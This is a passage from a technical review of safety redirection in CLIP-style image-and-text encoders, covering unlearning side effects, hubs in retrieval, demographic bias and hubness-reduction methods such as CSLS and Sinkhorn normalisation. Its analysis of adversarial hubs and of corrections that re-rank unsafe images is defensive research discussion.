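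"Dog" may already have been a hub in the original MERU. The model recognised nearly all dogs but little else, and Pujol Vidal and colleagues note that it often misclassified horses as dogs. Removing "dog" coincided with a large rise in accuracy on the other classes. Further training on the full data, including dogs, also raised that accuracy, to 56.4%, so the gain did not depend on removing the concept.

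Dog pictures did not merge with cat pictures. A simple classifier trained on the image embeddings after unlearning still recognised about 85% of the dogs in both models. Unlearning instead changed how the pictures related to the class prompts. In two-dimensional maps of MERU's embeddings, the dog texts had moved to where the cat texts were, while CLIP's texts stayed in their own groups. These details are uncertain because such maps distort distances and the team used only one random seed.

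The simplest explanation is that each picture went to its second-ranked class. If the "dog" prompt moves away from pictures of dogs, they are assigned to the next most similar prompt, which is often "cat". Predictions can therefore concentrate on a class that no one chose as a target. "Holster" could gain pictures of revolvers in the same way after redirection. One removed class can add only as many pictures as it has, but several removed classes with the same runner-up would all add to that runner-up's total.

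The team removed several concepts together, which could have tested this. But the published accuracies for those runs are identical on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### Damage close to what was forgotten

Unlearning can also harm items that should have stayed the same. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned image classifiers with a model retrained from scratch without the deleted pictures, and found the largest differences on pictures similar to the deleted ones. On handwritten digits, for example, deleting the nines did the most damage to the digits whose embeddings were closest to those of the nines.

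In a harder test, they deleted half of the couch pictures from the training data of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The retrained model still learned from the other half what a couch looks like. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Method | All test pictures | Couch test pictures | Couch training pictures that were kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 72.1 | 49.6 | 99.7 |
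| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 31.0 | 66.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 32.0 | 74.6 |
| Random labels | 67.9 | 50.2 | 88.2 |
| Local teacher | 70.8 | 43.0 | 97.4 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the deleted pictures. Influence unlearning estimates how much those pictures affected the model and removes that effect. Influence unlearning scores only 0.6 points below retraining in the first column, but 17.6 points below it on new pictures of couches. An average over all classes can also hide similar damage in a redirected encoder.

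Dolgova and Stich proved that when gradient ascent deletes one item from a simple linear model, the error added to another item is roughly proportional to the square of the two items' dot product. If all embeddings have length 1, an item with a similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one gains about four times as much error as an item with a similarity of 0.4.

They attribute much of the damage to unsuitable training targets. Random labels, for instance, train the model to classify a couch as an arbitrary object, and this partly carries over to similar pictures. They replace the random labels with predictions from a local teacher, a small network trained on the kept pictures most similar to the deleted ones. With these targets, the model recognised 53.4% of the deleted couches, close to the retrained model's 47.4%. When the teacher was trained on the least similar pictures instead, the figure was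 15.9%.

This supports the view that Safe-CLIP's poorly matched targets caused much of its lost accuracy, and that SafeR-CLIP's closer targets reduced the loss. It is weaker evidence about hubs, because Dolgova and Stich measured which pictures lost accuracy but did not count which classes received the wrong predictions. Their results suggest looking for changes among harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as kitchen knives or toy guns.

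### Separate anchors and shared anchors

Researchers have tested the choice of target more directly in image generators, where developers erase a concept by redirecting it to a target called an anchor. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five types of anchor for ten concepts, including cats, corgis, knives, Mickey Mouse and the Eiffel Tower, using the same erasure method and settings throughout. The table shows how much each type of anchor weakened the erased concept, related concepts and random unrelated ones, as a percentage of their original strength in the generated pictures.

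| Anchor type | Example for "corgi" | Erased concept | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Pembroke corgi | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Visually similar | dachshund | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Generic or empty | dog, or an empty prompt | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Sibling | poodle | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Far away | banana | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Distant anchors erased the concept most thoroughly but also did the most damage to other concepts. With every type of anchor, related concepts were damaged at least six times as much as unrelated ones. Generic anchors did slightly worse than sibling anchors on both main measures, but the differences were only a few tenths of a point between ten-concept averages and may not be meaningful.

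Many concepts could share a generic anchor, but this experiment erased one concept at a time, so none did. A later experiment in the same paper comes much closer to testing target reuse. Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from one generator, either redirecting all of them to "a person" or choosing an anchor for each. Both versions aimed to preserve the same 100 other celebrities. The team used two erasure methods, SPEED and MACE, and identified the people in the pictures with a face recogniser.

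| Method and anchor | Erased celebrities still recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SPEED, one shared anchor | 24.2% | 89.3% |
| SPEED, individual anchors | 12.7% | 88.7% |
| MACE, one shared anchor | 2.5% | 79.0% |
| MACE, individual anchors | 1.6% | 76.9% |

Sharing an anchor made erasure less complete but made the preserved celebrities slightly easier to recognise. In a similar experiment that redirected 100 artists' styles to "art", the shared anchor again gave slightly better results for preserved styles. This fits the calculation that reusing an anchor mainly affects the results for redirected inputs.

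The comparison does not isolate the effect of reusing an anchor, because "a person" is also a vaguer anchor than another celebrity, and some of the individually chosen anchors may overlap. Since the comparison measures what people look like in generated pictures, the closest equivalent of a hub would be all 100 erased celebrities having the same face, but the team did not measure how similar the new faces were to each other.

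### Harmful content does not lie in one direction

The calculation for linear correction suggests that redirection would favour the same items everywhere if all harmful queries moved in a common direction. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) provide some evidence against such a direction. They searched the text encoder of an image generator for a small set of directions common to all seven kinds of harm they studied, including violence, hate and self-harm, using 30 terms for each.

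They found that different kinds of harm had little in common. Two kinds of harm overlapped about as much as two unrelated kinds of harmless content, and less than different groups of dog breeds did. The terms for a single kind of harm effectively varied in about 22 directions, and all the harmful terms together in about 187. When the team built the common set from six kinds of harm, it covered the seventh much less well than it covered those six.

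This makes one hub for all harmful queries less likely and separate hubs for violence, drugs or nudity more plausible. A single hub is still possible, because Park and colleagues compared harmful terms with each other. Redirection moves a harmful caption to a harmless version of it, and those movements could have a component in common.

They also tested removing the common directions from every embedding. Harmless terms close to harmful ones, such as those for combat sports and medical emergencies, lost more of their ten nearest neighbours than ordinary terms did. Removing more directions increased the losses and began to affect ordinary terms as well. A classifier that detected 94.5% of harmful terms also flagged 27.0% of these borderline terms, compared with 3.4% of ordinary ones. As in the neighbour comparison for DES, nobody counted which terms replaced the lost neighbours.

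### Hubs made on purpose

Research on deliberate attacks shows how large a hub in an image-and-text search could become, which none of these experiments does. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *SELECT*, added a single manipulated image to a gallery of 5,000 COCO photographs and searched it with 25,000 captions, using the ImageBind encoder. On average, a photograph ranks first for five captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102, and the manipulated image for 21,136.

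R@1 fell from 48.4% to 10.9% on average over 100 such images. A benchmark that reports only the top ten results would show almost none of this drop, because one image can take only one of the ten places. The share of captions with a correct photograph among the first ten results fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

Counting only first-place rankings can also miss a hub. When the queries were photographs of birds and the gallery held 200 others, a manipulated image ranked first for only 4.1% of the queries in one version of CLIP, but in the top ten for 90.7%.

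Captions can also be hubs. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, found a single text whose CLIP similarity to many unrelated images was as high as that of human-written captions, or higher. This undermines the use of CLIP similarity to measure caption quality, because a high score doesn't show that a text describes the image.

Redirection is unlikely to produce hubs this extreme by accident, because attackers optimise for them and safety training does not. But these results show that the encoders allow one item to dominate a search.

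Hubs aimed at a single concept are a closer parallel to redirection, which may send queries about guns or drugs to the same few results. Zhang and colleagues made some of these hubs to target captions containing a certain word, and others to target small groups of captions with similar meanings. They then applied querybank normalisation, a common remedy for hubs that lowers the scores of items close to many typical queries. The table shows how often each kind of hub ranked first.

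| Hub | Queries counted | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Aimed at one word | Captions with that word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Aimed at similar captions | Those captions | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The remedy removed the general hubs but barely affected those aimed at a concept. It detects hubs by how close they are to a sample of typical queries, and captions about any one concept are rare in such a sample. Counting how often each hub ranks first across all queries would not help much either, because with the remedy in place, the hubs aimed at similar captions ranked first for only about 0.1% of the full set. That is a few dozen captions, fewer than for the strongest natural hub. If harmful queries are equally rare in ordinary use, a hub that dominates their results could go unnoticed too.

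## Who and what becomes over- or under-represented

A hub can dominate searches about one concept or one group of people without standing out in the overall counts. Items that never appear are just as easy to miss. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a music service where hubness keeps over a third of the songs from ever being recommended.

### When a hub becomes a bias

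An item's bad k-occurrence is the number of times it is among the k nearest neighbours of queries with a different label. Suppose a program guesses people's jobs by copying the label of the nearest stored photograph. The queries show 20 nurses, 10 female surgeons and 10 male surgeons. One stored photograph, labelled "nurse", is the nearest neighbour of 12 nurses, 6 female surgeons and 1 male surgeon. Its k-occurrence is 19 and its bad k-occurrence is 7. If the program makes no other errors, it mislabels 60% of the female surgeons and 10% of the male ones. To see this difference, one has to count bad k-occurrences separately for each group.

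Bad k-occurrence also does not detect bias when every result is correct. A photograph of a man cooking is a correct result for "a person is cooking", so a search that returned ten such photographs and none of women would produce no bad k-occurrences.

### Who appears in ordinary CLIP searches

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, measured this second kind of bias. They removed gender from the captions of two photo collections, COCO and Flickr30k, so that "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". They then searched with the new captions and gave each search a score of

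(M − W) / (M + W),

where M is the number of results that show only men and W the number that show only women. A search with no such results scores 0.

CLIP's average score was 0.26 on COCO with galleries of 1,000 photographs, 0.21 with 5,000, and 0.36 on Flickr30k. In a single search, a score of 0.36 would mean 68 photographs of men for every 32 of women. Part of this imbalance comes from the encoder. When the team deleted the 100 of about 500 numbers in each embedding that were most informative about gender, the results from the same galleries became more balanced.

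In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) examined whether associations in the embeddings carry over into search results. They used portraits of people from six groups: Asian, Black and white men and women. They compared each portrait's average similarity to 25 positive words with its average similarity to 25 negative words. They then used each portrait as a query, retrieved the 500 closest words from a set of about 20,000, and averaged how positive those words were.

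Across 114 analyses of this kind, covering three models and searches in both directions, the correlation between association and search result averaged 0.83. Some correlation is expected because both measures come from the same embeddings, but its strength varied between groups. The high average suggests that if redirection changes what an encoder associates with a group, search results will usually change too.

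These audits measured who appears, not how often each item does, so they cannot show whether hubs contributed to the imbalance.

### Who is in the pool of harmless targets

Safe-CLIP's redirection targets all come from COCO. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) reports how online workers judged the gender and skin tone of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photographs. The workers judged 47.4% of the people to be male and 23.7% female, and 61.0% to be lighter-skinned and 8.1% darker-skinned. They were unsure or disagreed about the rest. Only 226 photographs, or 1.4%, had a darker-skinned woman as the main person.

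This imbalance makes CLIP's gender scores harder to interpret. By the workers' judgments, photographs drawn at random from this set would score about 0.39, higher than CLIP's results on COCO. The figures are not directly comparable, because searches that return no men or women count as 0 and lower CLIP's average. But a high score alone does not show that an encoder adds to its gallery's imbalance.

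The make-up of the target pool does not directly determine search results either, since a search returns only images from its own gallery, but it could affect where embeddings end up. SafeR-CLIP chooses its target photographs by comparing captions, and COCO captions rarely mention race. Zhao and colleagues estimate that they mention it for 0.54% of people who appear Black and 0.03% of those who appear white. The selection can therefore hardly take skin tone into account. If it were random with respect to skin tone, the target for a harmful image of a darker-skinned woman would show another darker-skinned woman about 1.4% of the time. Training on such pairs might teach the encoder to ignore skin tone or to move these images towards photographs of lighter-skinned people. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

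Reusing targets would not change the expected 1.4%, but it would make a group more likely to be missing. A random draw of 200 photographs has a 94% chance of including at least one with a darker-skinned woman as its main person, compared with 13% for a draw of 10.

Some of COCO's captions are also harmful. Zhao and colleagues checked the training captions against a list of profane words and found 1,691 uses in 0.40% of the sentences. Some of the language was racist, sexist or homophobic. At that rate, about 660 of the 165,000 supposedly safe captions in ViSU would contain a listed word. Safe-CLIP would preserve these captions and redirect harmful ones towards them.

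### How crowding can hide a minority

Under-represented items can also disappear because too many similar items surround them. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, model a search in which each query has one correct document. The search fails if any other document is closer to the query. Let V be the volume of a ball around the query that just reaches the correct document, and λ the density of other documents there. The ball then contains λV of them on average. If they are scattered independently, the chance that it contains none, so that the search succeeds, is

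P = exp(−λV).

The search succeeds 90% of the time with an average of 0.1 competing documents, 37% with an average of 1, and 5% with an average of 3.

Ashrafi and Roth tested the idea by keeping a small group fixed while adding similar items from larger groups. They used CLIP to embed 50 pictures of otters. At first, the nearest neighbour of an otter picture was almost always another otter. After they added about 12,000 pictures of similar mammals, this was true less than 30% of the time. For summaries of film noir plots, the share whose nearest neighbour was also film noir fell below 20% after they added about 2,000 plots from related genres. These tests measured only the minority, and adding similar items makes any search harder, so the results do not show that the majority did better.

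The paper also describes majority regions as hubs, which the formula does not imply. A topic can dominate the results without any of its documents becoming a hub. Suppose there are 10,000 majority documents and 100 minority ones, with one query per document and k = 1. In the worst case, majority documents fill all 10,100 result slots. If 100 of them appear twice and the other 9,900 once, every minority document is an antihub, but there are no strong hubs and the skewness is exactly zero.

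The formula predicts that a document in a crowded region is less likely to be the nearest one to its own query, as the paper acknowledges in its appendix. Majority users lose less from this because the document that replaces the correct one usually covers the same topic.

Crowding and hubness also respond differently to the number of dimensions. Ashrafi and Roth produced the collapse in a two-dimensional simulation, and adding dimensions delayed it, whereas hubness usually grows with dimension. Hubs can still form near the centre of a majority topic's cluster, so the model is compatible with the claim that majority topics produce hubs, but it is not evidence for that claim.

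Under the model, redirection could make photographs harder to find in galleries that mix safe and unsafe images. If redirected images doubled the density everywhere, the probability P of retrieving a photograph from its caption would become P². A 90% chance would fall to 81% and a 40% chance to 16%, so photographs that were already hard to find would lose the largest share of their visibility.

### When a group's name counts as unsafe

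Bias can also enter through the definition of harm. For ViSUv2, the dataset behind ShieldCLIP, Poppi and colleagues grouped 578 concepts from an earlier safety dataset into 30 clusters. They turned the eight clusters least like ViSU's 20 categories into new categories. One cluster contains homophobia, biphobia, transphobia, two derogatory expressions, and "LGBTQ+individuals". They named the cluster "discrimination", so the ordinary name of a group became one of the concepts used to generate unsafe captions.

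The list only indirectly affects which captions ShieldCLIP redirects. To write each caption, the team randomly picked one of the 50 concepts closest to a harmless caption and had a language model work it in, with instructions to "prioritize offensive interpretations" of the concept. A second step labelled the result safe or unsafe. Captions written from "LGBTQ+individuals" are therefore likely to be mostly offensive, and training redirects the offensive ones. If the encoder rarely sees the group's name in harmless captions, it could learn to treat the name itself as a sign of harm.

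Suppose this happens with the word "gay", and the encoder comes to treat "a gay couple cutting their wedding cake" like "a couple cutting their wedding cake". In a gallery of 1,000 wedding photographs, 20 show gay couples. For the first query, a good encoder would fill the top ten results with these. If the redirected encoder chose among the wedding photographs without regard to the couple, only about one search in five would return any of them. The encoder would still get a perfect score on a safety test, because every photograph returned is harmless.

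ShieldCLIP's separate labels should limit this problem, because training does not redirect captions labelled safe. A neutral caption about a gay couple would teach the encoder to preserve that caption's meaning, if the dataset contains such captions and labels them correctly. Safe-CLIP lacks this protection. Its 20 categories name no identity group, but captions written for "hate" or "harassment" may still mention one.

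The labels may be least reliable for captions about particular groups, which matter most here. With 578 concepts, the human check of 1,000 generated pairs would include only about two pairs per concept, too few to show how often the labels are wrong for captions about one group. Indirect evidence also suggests that automated filters treat groups differently. Ghate and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Hong and others, which found that filters for CLIP's training data excluded material related to marginalised groups at higher rates. Poppi and colleagues warn that the automated definition of harm could marginalise some communities, but they do not report results by group.

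### Measurements after concept erasure

The closest group measurements come from image generators. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion by generating pictures from neutral prompts, such as "a person", and from prompts that specified a gender or ethnicity. The gender score is the neutral pictures' average similarity to pictures of men minus their average similarity to pictures of women. The ethnicity scores compare white people with Black or Asian people in the same way. A positive score means the neutral pictures look more like men or white people.

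The table shows the scores after each method erased sexual, violent and other unsafe content. CLIP measures similarity. FMN started from version 2.1 of the generator, and the other methods started from version 1.4.

| Generator | Men over women | White over Black | White over Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, original | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| CA | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| ESD | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
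| UCE | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| MACE | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Version 2.1, original | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| FMN | −0.002 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

The gender score rose slightly with all four methods applied to version 1.4, while some ethnicity scores rose and others fell. Wei and colleagues write that ESD amplifies both gender and ethnic bias. Their figures support this only for gender, since ESD's ethnicity scores never exceed the original generator's for any type of erased concept.

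FMN lowered all three scores, but it may not have made the generator fairer. It also damaged ordinary pictures, reducing the share in which a classifier recognised the requested object from 94.6% to 77.2%. If pictures of different groups become harder to tell apart, the scores move towards zero even when "a person" still produces mostly white men. Most of the score changes are also only a few thousandths. These results don't clearly show whether erasure increases or reduces bias, and they concern generators rather than redirected encoders. No published study seems to compare groups before and after Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP or ShieldCLIP training.

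### How redirection could reduce bias

Redirection might also remove biases that CLIP already has. Ghate and colleagues cite 2023 research by Wolfe and others on how models trained on web data perpetuate the sexual objectification of women and girls. If an ordinary portrait of a woman lies close to sexual captions, moving those captions away should make them less likely to appear when someone searches with the portrait. Redirection could similarly separate hateful captions about an ethnic or religious group from ordinary photographs of its members.

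ShieldCLIP's results offer indirect support. When Stable Diffusion used its text encoder, the share of harmful pictures produced from hate-related prompts fell from 40.5% to 4.5%. A different safety classifier, which was not used to build the training data, measured a fall from 16.1% to 1.9%. But the classifiers tested whether pictures were unsafe, not whether they demeaned a particular group, and the prompts were chosen to provoke harmful content. Testing for objectification would require harmless prompts and portraits, with separate results for each group.

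A fall in harmful pictures can also hide a loss of representation. Suppose 100 prompts about a group first produce 40 hateful pictures and 60 harmless pictures of its members. After redirection, 4 pictures are hateful, but only 20 of the 96 harmless ones show the group, so harmless pictures of the group have fallen by two thirds.

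## How well hubness reduction works, and what it would do to redirection

Querybank normalisation, which missed the hubs aimed at a single concept, is one of many methods that correct distances or similarities after training. An operator could add one of these methods to a redirected encoder without changing the encoder itself. They reduce hubs well in ordinary data, but in a gallery that also contains unsafe images, they can move results that redirection had pushed down back up the ranking.

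### Scaling distances to the neighbourhood

Only k points can be a hub's own nearest neighbours, so most of its neighbour relations run one way. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, compared methods that favour mutual neighbours. Zelnik-Manor and Perona had introduced one of them, local scaling, in 2005 as part of a clustering method. It turns the distance d between points x and y into the similarity

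exp( −d² / (σₓ σᵧ) ),

where σₓ is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. Points in crowded regions have a small σ, so the same distance counts as farther there. A variant called NICDM uses μₓ, the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours, and replaces d with

d / √(μₓ μᵧ).

Schnitzer and colleagues proposed a third method, mutual proximity. Let X and Y be the distances from x and from y to a randomly chosen other point. The mutual proximity of x and y is

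P(X > d and Y > d),

the share of other points that are farther than d from both. If one treats the two distances as independent, this becomes P(X > d) · P(Y > d), which is much cheaper to compute.

In an invented collection of 102 points, a hub h is slightly closer to x than a better match y is. Here k is 20, and for x, σ is 1.2 and μ is 1.0.

| | Hub h | Better match y |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d from x | 1.0 | 1.1 |
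| Its own σ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Its own μ | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Other points farther than d from x | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other points farther than d from the candidate | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

Local scaling gives h a similarity of exp(−1/0.96), or 0.35, and y a similarity of exp(−1.21/1.44), or 0.43. NICDM changes the distances to 1.25 for h and 1.10 for y. With the independence approximation, mutual proximity is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 for h and 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77 for y. All three methods now rank y first because they discount h's closeness to x, since h is close to many other points too.

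The approximation differs from the exact value here. Ten other points are within 1.1 of x and 15 are within 1.1 of y. If five points are in both groups, 80 of the 100 are farther than 1.1 from both x and y, so the exact value for y is 0.80. The approximation tends to underestimate the proximity of close neighbours because they usually share some of their own neighbours. Schnitzer and colleagues found that this did not make their results worse.

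The exact methods compare every point with every other, so doubling the collection at least quadruples the computation. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, timed them on 10,000 points using one processor core. Once the distances were known, full mutual proximity took 1,382 seconds. A version that assumes independent, normally distributed distances took 8 seconds, local scaling 4 and NICDM 3. Mutual proximity can also use a small random sample to estimate each point's distances. If the distances are roughly normal, 30 sampled points are enough for stable results, and the computation then grows only in proportion to the size of the collection.

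### Penalising popular items

In image-and-text search, most methods correct the similarities between queries and gallery items. Centering subtracts the average query q̄ from each query and the average item ḡ from each gallery item. The new similarity is

(q − q̄) · (g − ḡ) = q · g − q̄ · g − q · ḡ + q̄ · ḡ.

For a given query, only the first two terms differ between items. Centering therefore subtracts from each item's score its similarity to the average query, which is what makes central items hubs. It needs just one pass through the data, but it removes only the centrality that all queries share.

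CSLS, which researchers developed for translating words between languages, replaces the similarity s(q, g) with

2s(q, g) − r(q) − r(g).

Here r(g) is the item's average similarity to its K nearest queries, and r(q) is the query's average similarity to its K nearest items. Since r(q) is the same for every item, only r(g) affects the ranking.

Inverted softmax also comes from translation. An ordinary softmax divides a query's score for one item by its total over all items. The inverted version divides by the item's total over all queries b:

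exp(s(q, g)/τ) / Σ_b exp(s(b, g)/τ).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by τ gives the same ranking as

s(q, g) − τ log Σ_b exp(s(b, g)/τ).

All three methods subtract a fixed penalty from each item's score based on its estimated popularity, but they weight queries differently in that estimate. Centering gives every query equal weight, while CSLS counts only the K queries nearest the item. Inverted softmax counts every query but gives nearer ones more weight, especially when τ is small.

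A search engine's future queries are unknown, so it has to estimate the penalties from a stored sample of queries, the querybank. Bogolin and colleagues call this general procedure querybank normalisation and treat CSLS and inverted softmax as versions of it. With 5,000 captions in the bank and a million photographs in the gallery, the system computes five billion similarities once and afterwards needs only one stored penalty per photograph.

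Their own version, dynamic inverted softmax, corrects the ranking only if the query's uncorrected top result was also the top result for at least one caption in the bank. This protects the ranking when the bank is largely unrelated to the gallery.

Pan and colleagues extend inverted softmax by balancing the queries as well as the items. Suppose that two captions have these values of exp(s/τ) for two photographs:

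| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Caption 2 | 4 | 3 |

Both captions initially return A. Inverted softmax divides each column by its total, which gives 0.50 and 0.25 for caption 1, and 0.50 and 0.75 for caption 2, so caption 2 now returns B. Sinkhorn normalisation then divides each row by its total, and keeps alternating between columns and rows until all the rows have the same total and so do all the columns. The values settle at 0.63 and 0.37 for caption 1, and 0.37 and 0.63 for caption 2. The final ranking still uses a similarity plus one fixed number per photograph, but that number now depends on how strongly each caption matches everything else. This takes more computation because the system has to go through the whole table of similarities repeatedly.

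### Trials on general data

Schnitzer and colleagues tested mutual proximity and NICDM on 30 data sets, including medical measurements, text, images and music. The average skewness fell from 2.5 to 0.29 with mutual proximity and to 0.94 with NICDM. The corrected distances also improved nearest-neighbour classification, but mostly in data sets with many hubs. There were 34 statistically significant improvements in accuracy in the 13 data sets whose original skewness was above 1.4, but only three in the other 17, and no significant losses in any of them.

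The benefit varied widely. In a collection of Twitter posts about musicians, NICDM raised accuracy from 26.6% to 53.0%. In a drug-discovery data set with 100,000 features, NICDM reduced skewness only from 12.91 to 11.72, while mutual proximity reduced it to 1.66.

Feldbauer and Flexer later compared 12 methods on 50 data sets. They chose each method's settings on one part of the data and tested them on another. Local scaling, NICDM, mutual proximity and DisSim Local did well on both hubness and accuracy. (DisSim Local takes the squared distance between two points and subtracts each point's squared distance to the centre of its own neighbours.) Only local scaling was significantly more accurate than both ordinary distance and cosine similarity.

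Hubness and accuracy did not always improve together. One method, simhub, compares points by the neighbours they share and gives more weight to rare neighbours. It was among the best at reducing hubness, but its accuracy was significantly worse than that of either original measure. Localised centering increased hubness on average but was in the leading group for accuracy. Lower skewness alone therefore does not show that a correction has improved the neighbours.

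The benefit also depends on the neighbourhood size. In *Are we describing the same sound?*, Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) applied mutual proximity to text embeddings of 150 words that listeners had chosen to describe piano performances. They compared each word's neighbours with groups that professional musicians had made. With the correction set to eight neighbours, agreement rose by about 20% for lists of around eight words in all four encoders tested, but it fell for shorter lists. A correction tuned for ten results could therefore worsen a search page that shows only one or two.

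Salvy and colleagues made the most recent comparison, using the image and sound encoders whose hubs they had measured. The table gives averages over 17 combinations of encoder and data set, with k = 5.

| Correction | k-occurrence of the top 1%, relative to the average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 times | 20% |
| Mutual proximity, normal approximation | 4.5 times | 8% |
| Local scaling | 4.1 times | 5% |
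| DisSim Local | 3.3 times | 1% |
| CSLS | 3.2 times | 4% |
| NICDM | 3.1 times | 3% |
| ICDM | 1.7 times | 0% |

ICDM repeats NICDM until every point has nearly the same average distance to its neighbours. Schnitzer and colleagues considered it in 2012 but decided the gain was too small for the extra computing time, and later comparisons left it out. ICDM came first in all 17 combinations. The figures somewhat overstate how well most of the methods work, because Salvy and colleagues used whichever of four neighbourhood sizes gave the weakest hubs. The figures also measure how evenly the k-occurrences are spread, not whether the neighbours are good ones.

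### Trials on image and text search

Bogolin and colleagues tested the original CLIP on searches for COCO photographs. With a bank of training captions, dynamic inverted softmax raised R@1 from 30.3% to 34.8%. Pan and colleagues tested CLIP on Flickr30k, using either the test captions or training captions as the bank. The table shows R@1 as a percentage.

| Correction | Test captions as the bank | Training captions as the bank |
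|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Inverted softmax | 66.8 | 65.1 |
| Sinkhorn normalisation | 69.3 | 66.3 |
| Dual-bank Sinkhorn normalisation | – | 67.1 |

With the test captions, Sinkhorn normalisation also reduced the skewness from 2.24 to 0.07. But no working search engine has all its queries in advance, so the right-hand column is more realistic. The dual-bank version adds training photographs to the gallery while it estimates the penalties. Without them, the method has to divide the training captions among test photographs they do not describe, which distorts the penalties.

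Even the realistic figures come from a favourable test. Every photograph in Flickr30k has five captions, so a perfect search would return each photograph equally often, which is the balance that Sinkhorn normalisation imposes. Real users may search for dogs far more often than for otters, and a method that evens out the results would then rank dog photographs lower even for people who want them. The gains for such users may be smaller than the benchmark gains.

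The gains were smaller for video search. CLIP4Clip, a system built on CLIP, had an R@1 of 43.9% on the MSR-VTT collection. With training captions as the bank, inverted softmax raised it to 44.8%, ordinary Sinkhorn normalisation to 44.5%, and the dual-bank version to 45.2%. Pan and colleagues attribute the small gains to differences between the training captions and the test queries. Sinkhorn normalisation also needs a large bank. In their tests on Flickr30k, inverted softmax outperformed it when the bank was smaller than the set of test queries.

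A badly chosen bank makes retrieval worse. Bogolin and colleagues tried four banks of 5,000 captions each with an older video search system, which had an R@1 of 14.9% without correction.

| Source of the bank | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| Similar video collection | 16.5 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Audio descriptions of films | 13.4 | 11.6 | 14.9 |
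| Same collection, captions that return very few videos | 14.4 | 12.3 | 14.9 |

The film descriptions retrieved only a small subset of the videos, so they didn't help identify hubs among the rest. The fourth bank had the same problem even though its captions came from the right collection, which suggests that coverage of the gallery matters more than the source of the captions. Dynamic inverted softmax avoided the damage because it made almost no changes.

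If an operator put many redirected harmful captions in the bank, those captions might cover the gallery as poorly as the film descriptions did. But without them, the bank could miss hubs that only harmful queries produce.

### How a correction can bring unsafe results back

Suppose that a harmful caption now has a similarity of 0.80 to a safe photograph and 0.70 to an unsafe image in the same gallery. Redirection has worked, since the safe photograph ranks first. But it is also the target of many other harmful captions, so its average similarity to its nearest queries, r(g), is 0.70. For the unsafe image, which few queries now approach, r(g) is 0.40. CSLS gives

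- 2 × 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.90 for the safe photograph, and
- 2 × 0.70 − 0.40 = 1.00 for the unsafe image.

The unsafe image now ranks first. (CLIP's similarities between captions and photographs are usually much lower than these invented figures, but only the differences matter.) The correction has worked as designed, penalising an item that many queries return and helping one that few return. In a mixed gallery, successful redirection causes many queries to return the safe targets and few to return the unsafe images.

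The operator could estimate r(g) from harmless queries only. If the safe photograph's value then falls to 0.45 while the unsafe image's stays at 0.40, the safe photograph scores 1.15 and ranks higher. But the unsafe image's value may fall as well, since harmless captions are unlikely to resemble it. If it falls to 0.20, the unsafe image scores 1.20 and again ranks higher. The safe photograph stays ahead only if its r(g) exceeds the unsafe image's by less than twice its lead in similarity, which here means less than 0.20 for a lead of 0.10. Using only harmless queries makes it more likely that the safe photograph stays ahead but doesn't guarantee it.

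Dynamic inverted softmax offers no firm protection either. If even one harmless caption in the bank has the safe photograph as its top result, the method corrects the scores of all items, including the unsafe ones, whenever that photograph ranks first for a harmful query.

Methods that scale distances carry a similar risk. Salvy and colleagues explain that ICDM expands the space around points in crowded regions and contracts it around isolated points, which makes the isolated points easier to reach. If training has moved unsafe images into an empty part of the space, ICDM would partly undo that isolation. Salvy and colleagues were judging generated pictures by their distance to real ones, and ICDM could make a generated picture that lay far from all real pictures look realistic. To prevent this, they filter out any picture whose scaling factor differs too much from those of its neighbours,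 checking at two neighbourhood sizes. A similar filter might catch isolated unsafe images, but not those that redirection has moved in among safe photographs.

Sinkhorn normalisation requires every gallery item to receive the same total weight. If half the images in a gallery are unsafe, they must receive half the total, even if no caption should return any of them. The weight can be spread so thinly that few unsafe images rank first, but the requirement still works against redirection. Inverted softmax also gives every item the same total, so it has the same problem.

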